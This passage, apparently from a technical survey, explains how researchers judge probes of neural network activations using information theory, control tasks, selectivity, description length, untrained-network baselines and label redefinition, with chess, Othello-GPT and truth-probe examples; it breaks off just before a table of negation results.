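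The shortfall has two parts. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates miscalibration, meaning probabilities that do not match actual frequencies, from information that the predictor discards. Suppose that, given the activations, the true probability of "occupied" is 0.9 in half of the positions and 0.1 in the other half. A probe that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because e5 is occupied half the time. Its loss is 1 bit, of which 0.47 is uncertainty that remains given the activations and 0.53 is information that the probe discards. A probe that separates the two halves but answers 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.68 bits. It discards no information, so the 0.21 bits above the minimum come from overconfidence. Rescaling a probe's outputs on fresh data can remove the overconfidence but cannot restore discarded information, so it is an easy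 way to check which kind of shortfall a probe has.

### The input sets the limit

No calculation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with something else, a rule called the data-processing inequality. The network computes its activations from the record of moves, so they cannot contain more information about e5 than the record does.

Pimentel and colleagues add that the activations contain no less, either. If no two inputs produce the same activation, one could in principle work back from the activation to the input. With S for the input and f for the network up to the probed layer,

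I(T;S) ≥ I(T;f(S)) ≥ I(T;f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T;S)

so all the terms are equal. They assumed that activations are unique and called the assumption mild. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for transformers that predict the next token. With probability 1 over the random starting weights, and after any finite number of training steps, different inputs give different final activations at the last position. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts without finding two identical states at any layer. Their algorithm recovers a prompt by trying out candidate tokens one position at a time, and it reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It needs the activations at every position, and an efficient way to work back from the last one alone is still missing.

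In the chess example, it follows that the activation at the end of the record carries the full 1 bit about what stands on e5, because the moves determine it. If the probe's loss is 0.5 bits, all of that loss is the probe's shortfall. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. But their theorem also covers untrained networks, which have learned nothing about chess. "The activation carries no information about e5" can therefore explain a wrong reading only if it means that the activation carries none in a form that some reasonable kind of probe, or the rest of the network, could use.

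Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest lower limit on the mutual information. That follows if we want to know the mutual information, but a probe can perform perfectly and never reveal an error in the network. Suppose a probe recovers the moves from the activation and then runs an ordinary chess program. Its loss would be zero, and it would read e5 correctly even in games where the network sends a rook through the pawn. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect probe gives insight into the language and not into the activations, and they suggest that researchers study how easily a probe can extract the information.

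Their experiment also shows how large the shortfall can be. They estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about words' parts of speech in eleven languages, and did the same for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A BERT activation determines which word it belongs to, so it must carry at least as much information as the fastText vector. In Turkish, however, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, which would mean an impossible gain of −0.13 bits from using BERT. This happened even though they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute the result to the divergence term, which was larger for the BERT probe than for the fastText one.

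A later paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), traces the counterintuitive results to the assumption that the true probabilities are known. It proposes a measure for a learner with limited data, for which processing can help and extra information can hurt. With very few labelled examples, the paper's learner predicted labels less well from BERT's activations than from label frequencies alone.

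### Information that a kind of probe can use

An encrypted message carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is reading. They fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, and replace the ideal predictor with the best member of the family:

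H_V(T|R) = the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach from R

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Here H_V(T) is the lowest loss the family can reach without seeing the activation. If V contains every possible function, this *usable information* equals the mutual information. For smaller families, usable information can be much lower, and processing can increase it, as decryption does.

In the earlier example, a piece is white when two numbers have the same sign. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the numbers carry 1 bit of information about "white", but the usable information is zero for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with a few hidden units.

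Usable information also makes the ambiguous loss easier to interpret. If 0.5 bits is the lowest loss that any linear probe can reach, then linear probes can use 0.5 bits, whatever the total is. A trained probe may still fall short of the best one in its family, but for simple families Xu and colleagues bound the error of the estimate, and this bound shrinks as the number of examples grows.

Researchers often want to know what an activation adds to a simpler baseline, such as the number of moves played. That number helps predict whether e5 is occupied, so it may account for part of a probe's success. The usual method is to train another probe on the baseline and subtract its score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an activation that recorded only the exceptions to the baseline would score worse than the baseline, even though it contained exactly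 what the baseline lacks. They instead train one probe on the baseline joined to the activation, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in performance estimates the usable information that the activation adds.

They tried this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account, and used the word's context-free vector as the baseline. The first layer added 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second added 0.16 when measured by simple subtraction. The figures were 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing. About half of the decline that subtraction showed between the layers was in information that the word alone already gave. So when a probe does worse at a deeper layer, some of what it can no longer read may have been available from the word itself, without any context.

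Hewitt and colleagues also reply to the data-processing argument. A code that assigned every sentence its own whole number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

### A false value that loses no information

A network can misrepresent a fact about its input even when its activation has full mutual information with that fact. In an invented chess network, a number m in the activation is +1 when e5 is occupied and −1 when it is empty. The values are swapped after White has castled queenside, which is true of 10% of positions, and another number, k, marks those positions. Together, m and k determine whether e5 is occupied, but the later layers use only m. After White castles queenside, they therefore let a rook pass through a pawn on e5 and stop it when e5 is empty.

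Together, m and k determine whether e5 is occupied, so they carry the full 1 bit. A probe with a few hidden units can learn to reverse m whenever k marks the position. Its loss is close to zero, and its readings are correct even where the network acts on a false value. The arithmetic probes that gave correct sums when the model's answer was wrong may have worked in a similar way. If e5 is occupied half the time in both kinds of position, the best linear probe can only follow m with 90% confidence. Its loss is 0.47 bits, and it is wrong in the same 10% of positions as the later layers.

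The linear probe reads the value that the later layers act on, but researchers going by the loss would choose the probe with hidden units and blame the linear probe's false readings on its low capacity. When a nonlinear probe succeeds where linear probes fail, that is ordinarily evidence that the linear probes have too little capacity, but it doesn't rule out a misrepresentation by the network.

A second network could have exactly the same activations but later layers that use k to reverse m when needed. This network would not misrepresent e5. Every probe would still have the same loss on both networks, because the loss depends only on the activations and the true labels, while misrepresentation depends on what the later layers do. Othello-GPT seems to contain a harmless reversal of this kind. It stores discs as "mine" or "yours", so the value for a black disc changes with the player to move,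 and the network still plays legally.

A probe with the same structure as a later part of the network measures what that part could extract after suitable training, which may be more than it does extract. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the same structure as the component that receives the activation. They built a probe in the form of one of BERT's attention heads, the units that determine which other words to draw on, and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits. But none of BERT's own attention heads, with the weights BERT had learned, produced anything that closely resembled a sentence's structure. In the chess example, a later layer may well be able to reverse m after queenside castling but not have learned to do it.

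### From the average to a single reading

Probes with the same average loss can make very different readings. A probe that gives the true label a probability of 0.71 in every position has a loss of 0.5 bits and never makes a false reading. Another probe could also average 0.5 bits by having almost no loss in 95% of positions and a loss of 10 bits in the other 5%. In that 5%, it gives the true label a probability of about one in a thousand, so its readings there are confident and false.

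Something similar happens with real probes. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. On held-out problems the probe was well calibrated overall. They then sorted the wrong answers by restarting the model from points along its reasoning. For the larger of two models, when the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested, the probe rated 47% of the wrong answers as at least 50% likely to be correct. When a single step had put the right answer out of reach, it did so for 81%. Wrong answers were a minority, so the probe could make these errors and still be well calibrated on average.

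A probe with a different training design reversed the order when applied to the same activations. The original probe scored a randomly chosen answer ruined by a single step above a randomly chosen recoverable one 76% of the time, and the new probe did so 40% of the time. The probes differed in their labels and in several details of training, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. But the activations alone did not determine which kind of wrong answer scored higher.

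There are ways to score a single case. Harding measures the information in one activation, relative to a given probe, by how certain the probe's prediction is. This measure ignores the truth, so a confident false reading counts as more informative than a hesitant true one. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, take the true label into account. For an activation r with true label t, their pointwise measure is

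log₂ q(t|r) − log₂ q₀(t)

where q is a predictor trained with the activations and q₀ is one trained without them. Averaged over the dataset, it gives the usable information, but a single value can be negative. If the predictor without the activation gives "pawn on e5" a probability of 0.10, and the probe that sees the activation gives it 0.05, the value is −1 bit.

Even this number depends on the dataset and the model that makes the predictions, as well as on the activation. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the same sentence with the same label would score differently in a set of restaurant reviews than in a set of film reviews. On the collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from which Harding took the example about waltzes, scores from different models had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.65, and some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabeled. For the pawn on e5, a value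 of −1 bit means that using the activation made the prediction worse. We would expect this if the network had lost track of the pawn or if the probe had been trained on too few positions like this one.

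## Control experiments on the probe: random labels, selectivity and untrained networks

A probe's average loss depends on both what the activations contain and how well the probe reads them, and we cannot calculate the two parts separately. Control experiments can still help distinguish them. Researchers can train the probe on labels unrelated to the property, or on activations from an untrained network, and measure how well it performs.

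### A random tag for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines the risk that a probe memorises words. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, and an activation usually contains enough information to identify its word. A probe could therefore memorise each word's usual part of speech ("table" is a noun, "the" is a determiner) and score well even if the network had learned nothing about grammar.

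Their control task measures how well a probe can learn such a list. They gave each *word type*, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. Every occurrence of the word got the same tag, so "table" might be an adverb throughout. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, because grammar and context don't help. Even a probe that remembered every tag from training would score below 100%, because some words in the test sentences never appeared in training.

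Their other task was to find each word's grammatical parent. In "the old dog barked", the parent of "old" is "dog". The answer is a position in the sentence, so for the control they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

The probes read activations from the first of ELMo's two context-sensitive layers and trained on about 40,000 sentences. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For parents, a bilinear probe took the place of the linear one. It scores a pair of words by multiplying numbers from one activation with numbers from the other and taking a weighted sum. These were the accuracies, in per cent:

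| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity | Parent | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The linear part-of-speech probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and still got 71.2% of the random tags right, so its selectivity is 26.0 percentage points. The probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity is 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real tags may have come from memorizing words better.

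One selectivity in the table is negative, meaning that a probe predicted the arbitrary rules slightly better than the real grammar. The arbitrary rules only require the probe to recognise a word, which is easier than finding its parent, so the negative value doesn't show that ELMo lacks grammatical information.

The neural probes were much larger than they needed to be. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real parts of speech fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences also made part-of-speech probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity and sometimes reduced it, although it was then the most popular way to constrain a probe.

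### What selectivity can decide

If a probe can learn almost any assignment of labels to words, its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the network has computed the property. Measuring selectivity helps detect this problem.

A probe's low selectivity is also some reason to distrust its false readings. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten neural ones on parts of speech and compared their mistakes. The neural probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. If so, the probes themselves produced the wrong tag, and ELMo may not have represented it anywhere.

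Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same example. They argue that because the neural probes made fewer mistakes overall, the best protection against misreading a network is the most accurate probe available. They are right about the number of mistakes, but explaining a particular false reading also requires knowing what kind of mistakes the probe tends to make. A probe that combines features freely can produce values that no other part of the network would.

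High selectivity doesn't show that a probe is strong enough. In the parent task, the bilinear probe was more than three times as selective as the probe with two hidden layers, but it was wrong about 11.0% of words, against 6.1%. The less selective probe was therefore right about at least 44% of the words that the bilinear probe got wrong, or at least 4.9% of all words. Some of its advantage may come from memorization, but it had only the same activations to work from. Someone who trusted the bilinear probe because of its selectivity, and attributed its errors to ELMo, would often have been mistaken.

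If a selective linear probe reads "empty" for e5, where there is a pawn, it probably did not memorise its training positions, which rules out one of the eight explanations. Too little capacity, a badly defined target, the wrong layer and a real misrepresentation are all still possible. To rule out a weak probe, researchers need a positive control, which shows that the probe can detect something known to be present.

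Low selectivity is also weak evidence that information is absent. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports selectivity below 10% at one internal position and treats this as consistent with its claim that the position carries no information specific to the answer. The same result could also occur if the position carries that information but the probe cannot read it.

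Selectivity is more useful for comparing layers. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly less accurately from ELMo's second layer than from its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to read from the second layer, which deprives the probe of a shortcut while the grammatical information stays. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the word's context-free vector directly, later supported this explanation. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part-of-speech information available from the word alone declined in deeper layers, while the rest persisted.

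### Changing the activation instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline, but object to using random tags for it. Each word gets one fixed random tag, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, although in English it can be either. The task therefore has none of the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, and a lookup table solves it as well as anything can. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since much of knowing a language is knowing its words.

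Their alternative keeps the real labels and removes information from the activation. A *control function* c replaces each activation R with a vector that depends only on the word, and the *gain* is the information about the property T that this loses:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

In English, the best probes left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when given its fastText vector and 0.23 bits when given its BERT activation, so the estimated gain from context was 0.16 bits. Across eleven languages, the estimated gain was positive in only five and always below 9% of the total uncertainty. For the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, the gain was positive in every language but never more than about 12%.

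A control function shows how much of a probe's success a simpler input could explain. For chess, the control function c might keep only the last few moves. If a probe given those moves reads e5 as accurately as a probe given the activation, the second probe's correct readings are no evidence that the network tracks the board. However, both probes are imperfect, and this affects the estimated gain. The estimate for Turkish was negative, which is impossible for the true gain.

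Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two kinds of control are equivalent. If we measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, its error has the same form as the error in the gain: the probe's shortfall on the real task minus its shortfall on the control. The error is small if the two shortfalls are about equal, but nobody can measure whether they are.

Zhu and Rudzicz also trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave correlations just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison is fair, but with correlations this low, the two criteria could easily rank different probes first.

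### How many bits it takes to send the labels

Another response is to measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes the task as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The message needs enough bits to cover the probe's surprisal at the labels and, because Bob doesn't have the trained probe, additional bits to account for the probe itself. The total number of bits is the *description length*.

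Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways. The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights, and charges more for weights that have to be precise. The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels, 0.1% of the data, without using a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

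online length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn a property, the later blocks add little to the code length, so the total is short.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using probes with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The online code, a measure of description length, was longer for the random tags, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. On the first context-sensitive layer, the code took about 0.10 bits per word for real tags and 0.54 for random ones. On the word vectors, accuracy was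 higher for the random tags with eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

Description length therefore makes the choice of probe size less important. But it is a total over the whole dataset, so a reading of e5 can be false even when the code is short. If the code length per label is still falling at the last block, the probe had not finished learning, and more training positions might correct the false reading.

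### A prompt with a good memory

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried a probe without a separate classifier. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed, placed 200 trainable vectors in front of each sentence, and trained those vectors so that GPT-2's next-token prediction gave the right tag. Because GPT-2 does most of the computation, they expected such a prompt to learn little by itself.

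The prompt reached 94.28% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags, slightly better than a neural probe and clearly better than a linear one. On random tags it reached 74.48%. Its selectivity, the difference between these two accuracies, was 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the neural probe and 40.81 for the linear probe, so the prompt was the least selective of the three.

They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The prompt had memorised the random tags better than either probe on the trained network, but here its accuracy dropped to 7.66%, barely above the 6.58% that comes from always giving the most common tag. The neural probe still reached 45.71% and the linear one 35.76%.

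Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang described their control tasks as ones that only the probe itself could learn. No network learns the random tags in advance, but a trained network can make words easier to recognise, and recognising words is most of the task. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation has a related weakness, since it treats the random labels as independent of the activations. Once the labels are assigned, the word determines its label and the activation determines the word, so the activation contains all the information needed to predict the label. Networks differ in how easily a probe can use that information.

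The result on the untrained network doesn't show how much a prompt can memorise, either. A prompt acts through the network's own layers, and random layers may compute nothing it can use. Li and colleagues don't settle on an explanation.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is also a useful control. It has the same architecture as the trained network and receives the same inputs, but its weights are random, so any success a probe has with it must come from the input and the probe.

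*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number.

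Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a fully randomised BERT, which had learned nothing. They ran 300 film-review sentences through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a simple probe on the averages to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe still beat chance. A plausible reason is that random layers preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" indicate that a review is negative.

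To test a trained network against this baseline, they train the same kind of probe on many randomised copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that match or beat the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

One study compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 randomised copies of it, using 1,000 sentences for sentiment. The probes on the trained BERT clearly outperformed guessing at every layer, but the difference from the randomised copies was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, the difference was significant only in the middle layers.

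The experiment shows that beating chance is too easy a test, but not that BERT fails to represent sentiment. With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so at the usual 5% threshold a layer fails if even one copy happens to match or beat BERT. The later layers also showed a clear upward trend in sentiment relative to the randomised copies.

It also matters which weights the researchers randomise. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed a small language model for the latitude and longitude of places. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. This baseline is stricter because the word vectors already contain some geographic information, but the trained network beat it by the final layers. Hewitt and Liang had used a similar baseline, an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe identified parts of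 speech with 96.3% accuracy from this baseline and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 points on the baseline and 31.4 on the second layer.

High selectivity shows that the real labels are easier to predict than arbitrary ones. This can be true of the input before a network has done anything useful with it, and the selectivity of 20.6 came from layers that had never learned anything. That result counts against the interpretation of Barez and colleagues, who write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the property.

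Description length separates trained and untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In Voita and Titov's experiments, randomising ELMo's weights above the word vectors lowered part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. Across seven tasks, two layers and both codes, the randomised network had the longer code in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception was at the second layer, in the task of identifying which phrases refer to the same thing.

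Karvonen's chess probes pass this test easily, since they did far better on trained networks than on untrained ones. An untrained network could also help explain a single false reading. Its later layers do nothing useful with the probed activation, so every false reading from it is a decoding error. Suppose we run the same game through an untrained chess network, and a probe trained on that network also reads e5 as "empty". The move record or the probe's training data may then be enough to produce the mistake. This would be further evidence of probe error, but the trained network could still be misrepresenting the square, because it could have learned the same misleading pattern.

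### Changing the rules of the world

Neither random labels nor random weights directly test whether a probe computes the property itself. A strong probe might reconstruct the chess board from traces of the moves, yet fail on random labels because they follow no rules it could learn. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) introduces a control for this case, which replaces the real rules with different ones that are just as hard to compute.

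One language model was trained on a million short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and the actions between them, but not the intermediate grids. Probes were then trained to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

The rules of the grid world can affect the probe's accuracy along three paths. They shape the text that the model learns from, the labels that the probe learns from, and the labels in the probe's test. Only the path through the model's training text tells us what the model has learned. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the model learned from world A and the probe's training and test labels come from world B. The model's contribution is then

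acc(real, real) − acc(altered, real)

To measure this directly, one would have to train a whole new model in the altered world. Jin and Rinard instead keep the model and retrain the probe, which gives

acc(real, real) − acc(real, altered)

This difference is never larger than the model's contribution if acc(real, altered) is at least acc(altered, real). A further condition requires acc(altered, altered) to be at least acc(real, real), so that the altered world is no harder than the real one. In the altered world, "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. Both conditions hold by symmetry, because the commands have only traded effects.

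If a probe calculated the robot's position from the list of actions, it could learn either set of rules equally well, and the difference in accuracy would be about zero. By the end of the model's training, the difference was positive for both linear and neural probes. For states after 6 to 10 actions, which the model had seen as final grids, a probe with two hidden layers was about 51% accurate and the difference was about 15 points. For shorter and longer programs, the probe was more accurate, at about 58%, but the difference was only about 7 points, so the evidence that the model contributed to the probe's accuracy was weaker.

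A result near zero is harder to interpret. When Jin and Rinard changed only the turns, by swapping left and right, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. They attribute this to the similarity of the two worlds, in which the robot's paths are mostly mirror images. They conclude that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough to accept that the model has learned the hidden states, but that one negative result is not enough to reject it.

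The method also needs a believable alternative world, and not every property has one. Jin and Rinard illustrate this by asking what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Chess poses a different problem because most recorded games would become illegal if the pieces moved differently, whereas any list of robot commands still makes sense under altered rules.

### Matching the control to the shortcut

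Control tasks are now common, but many differ from Hewitt and Liang's by giving each example its own random label, so nothing learned in training carries over to new examples. A probe that had memorised every training example would still guess on the test, so a chance score there is little evidence about its capacity. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles labels this way in a three-class task, and average accuracy falls to 0.332, almost exactly chance. The paper concludes that its probes depend on meaningful labels, but the result is mainly a check that the test is sound, for example that no test examples have slipped into the training data.

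A control task can measure memorisation on new data only if the items given random labels recur in that data, as words do in language. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) follow this principle in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they track how decodable various properties become as language models train. They assign random labels to words as a control for parts of speech, and to pairs of neighbouring tokens as a control for statistics about those pairs, since a probe could memorise the pairs.

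Whole chess positions hardly ever recur after the opening, so a random label for each position would make almost any probe look selective. A better control would assign random labels to a feature that recurs and that the probe might use, such as the last move or the number of moves played.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built controls of this kind for a shortcut based on position. They studied two language models that write out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). They copied the activation at each reasoning step into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes trained to predict this label from the activation alone had an average AUC over 25 tasks of 0.84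 for one model and 0.80 for the other, where 0.5 is chance.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe trained to predict whether an activation would help could therefore do fairly well by detecting only its position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two sets of control probes to see how much of the real probe's performance this could explain, and defined selectivity as the real probe's AUC minus the control probe's.

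In the *origin control*, all activations at the same position in the chain get the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the position and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang's random tags work the same way, but with words instead of positions. Control probes reached an average AUC of about 0.6, which left a selectivity of 0.22 for one model and 0.20 for the other. The control rules out the explanation that the probes succeed only by memorising a label for each position.

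The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between each activation and its outcome. The most a probe can then learn is that early positions succeed more often. Control probes reached only 0.55 and 0.53, and selectivity was positive for all 50 real probes, with averages of 0.28 and 0.26. The real probes must therefore distinguish recovering from failed activations at the same position, rather than only tracking how success varies along the chain.

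*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar idea for networks that update a quantity step by step, such as whether a running count is odd or even. It gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserves any pattern over positions. Control probes trained on these labels were only as accurate as position alone allows, about 50% for odd and even, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect.

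Averages can hide a task on which the probe does only about as well as its controls. For one model's answers to questions about causes, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe had an AUC of only 0.52, and its selectivity was −0.02 against the origin control and 0.04 against the within-position control. These results give almost no reason to believe that the probe reads anything beyond position on that task. The low score could mean that the two kinds of activation do not differ there, or that they differ in a way that a linear probe cannot detect.

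Even where both controls succeed, they exclude only shortcuts based on position. Activations from easier questions may recover the answer more often. Shuffling labels within a position removes this correlation from the control probe's training data but not from the real probe's, so a real probe that detected only question difficulty would still show positive selectivity. Shortcuts based on the text need a separate control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a comparison classifier on short strings of characters from the input, without activations, to measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels. For the chain-of-thought probes, a comparable test would compare recovering and failed activations from the same question and at similar positions, so that neither difficulty nor position could separate them.

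## Experiments that change the probe's data, target or layer

Tests with random labels and untrained networks show how well a probe can score for the wrong reasons, but they rarely explain a particular false reading. A more direct approach is to keep the network fixed, change one choice about the probe, and check whether the false reading persists. Researchers can redefine the labels, retrain the probe on different examples, or read from another layer or position in the text. The network does the same computation each time, so any difference between the readings comes from the probe.

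Suppose a probe reads "empty" for e5 when a pawn is there, but reads "pawn" after being retrained on more positions in which e5 is occupied. Poor training data then explain the first reading, so it is no longer evidence against the network. The network could still be wrong, because the retrained probe may have picked up a correct trace that the later layers don't use. If the retrained probe still reads "empty", unrepresentative data become a less likely explanation, and the others, including an error by the network, become more likely. How much less likely depends on how much the data changed, so adding fifty positions to ten thousand would hardly test the explanation.

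### Relabelling the discs in Othello

Othello-GPT is the clearest case of false readings that went away with new labels. *Emergent World Representations* trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes, at the third of eight layers, misclassified 20.4% of squares. The lowest error on a network with random weights was 26.7%, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. For probes with a hidden layer, the lowest error was 1.7%, at the seventh layer, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. *Emergent World Representations* concluded that if Othello-GPT represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

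*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* kept the network and still used linear probes, but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. On 1,000 held-out games, the lowest error fell to 0.4% of squares, compared with 25.0% for linear colour probes and 1.3% for nonlinear colour probes. The colour figures differ slightly from those of the first study.

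As in the earlier example of the two signs, the labels mattered because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two. The players take turns, so a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move, and over a whole game its colour has almost no correlation with whether it is "mine" or "yours". The new labels don't require the probe to combine ownership and turn.

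A linear probe for colour can still separate occupied squares from empty ones. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that classified all of those correctly and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about half of the other 47%, or 23.5% of squares, which is close to the errors in both studies. Most of the false readings therefore probably arose because the probes detected the discs but could not distinguish their colours. A false "white" was nearly always the probe's error rather than Othello-GPT's.

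To get a disc's colour from the new probe, researchers have to combine its reading with the player to move, which they know from the game. This is harmless if they only want to know whether the network still represents a disc correctly, but the new probe measures something slightly different from the old one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the board in this linear form in networks with one, four and eight layers, although the one-layer network did not use it to choose its moves.

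Someone who tries enough ways of relabelling the data may find one that fits by luck. Luck could easily explain why one disputed reading comes out right, but it can't plausibly explain 99.6% accuracy over the whole board. There may also be more than one reasonable target. *Emergent Linear Representations* describes a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly, or that it represents the square of the distance linearly. The formula for gravity uses the square, so the second description may suit the network better.

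Even with the new labels, the probes read the board less accurately towards the end of games. From about the middle of the game, the network also increasingly found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probes read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler methods may be enough to find them. The paper leaves open whether the network computes the board less fully because it has these methods, or learned them because it could not compute the board well. Either way, a badly chosen target is no longer a good explanation for the late errors.

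### Truth probes and the word "not"

Othello-GPT's colour probes scored badly from the start, so researchers had a reason to look for a fault. But a probe can also score well on held-out examples and then fail on a different kind of example. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes meant to tell whether a statement was true from a language model's activations. They used LLaMA 30b, an older model with 60 layers, and each probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. The statements came in seven sets on topics such as animals, chemical elements, companies and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann trained each probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, so that it could not succeed by learning about a single topic.

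The probes did fairly well. Then Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These were the accuracies, in per cent:

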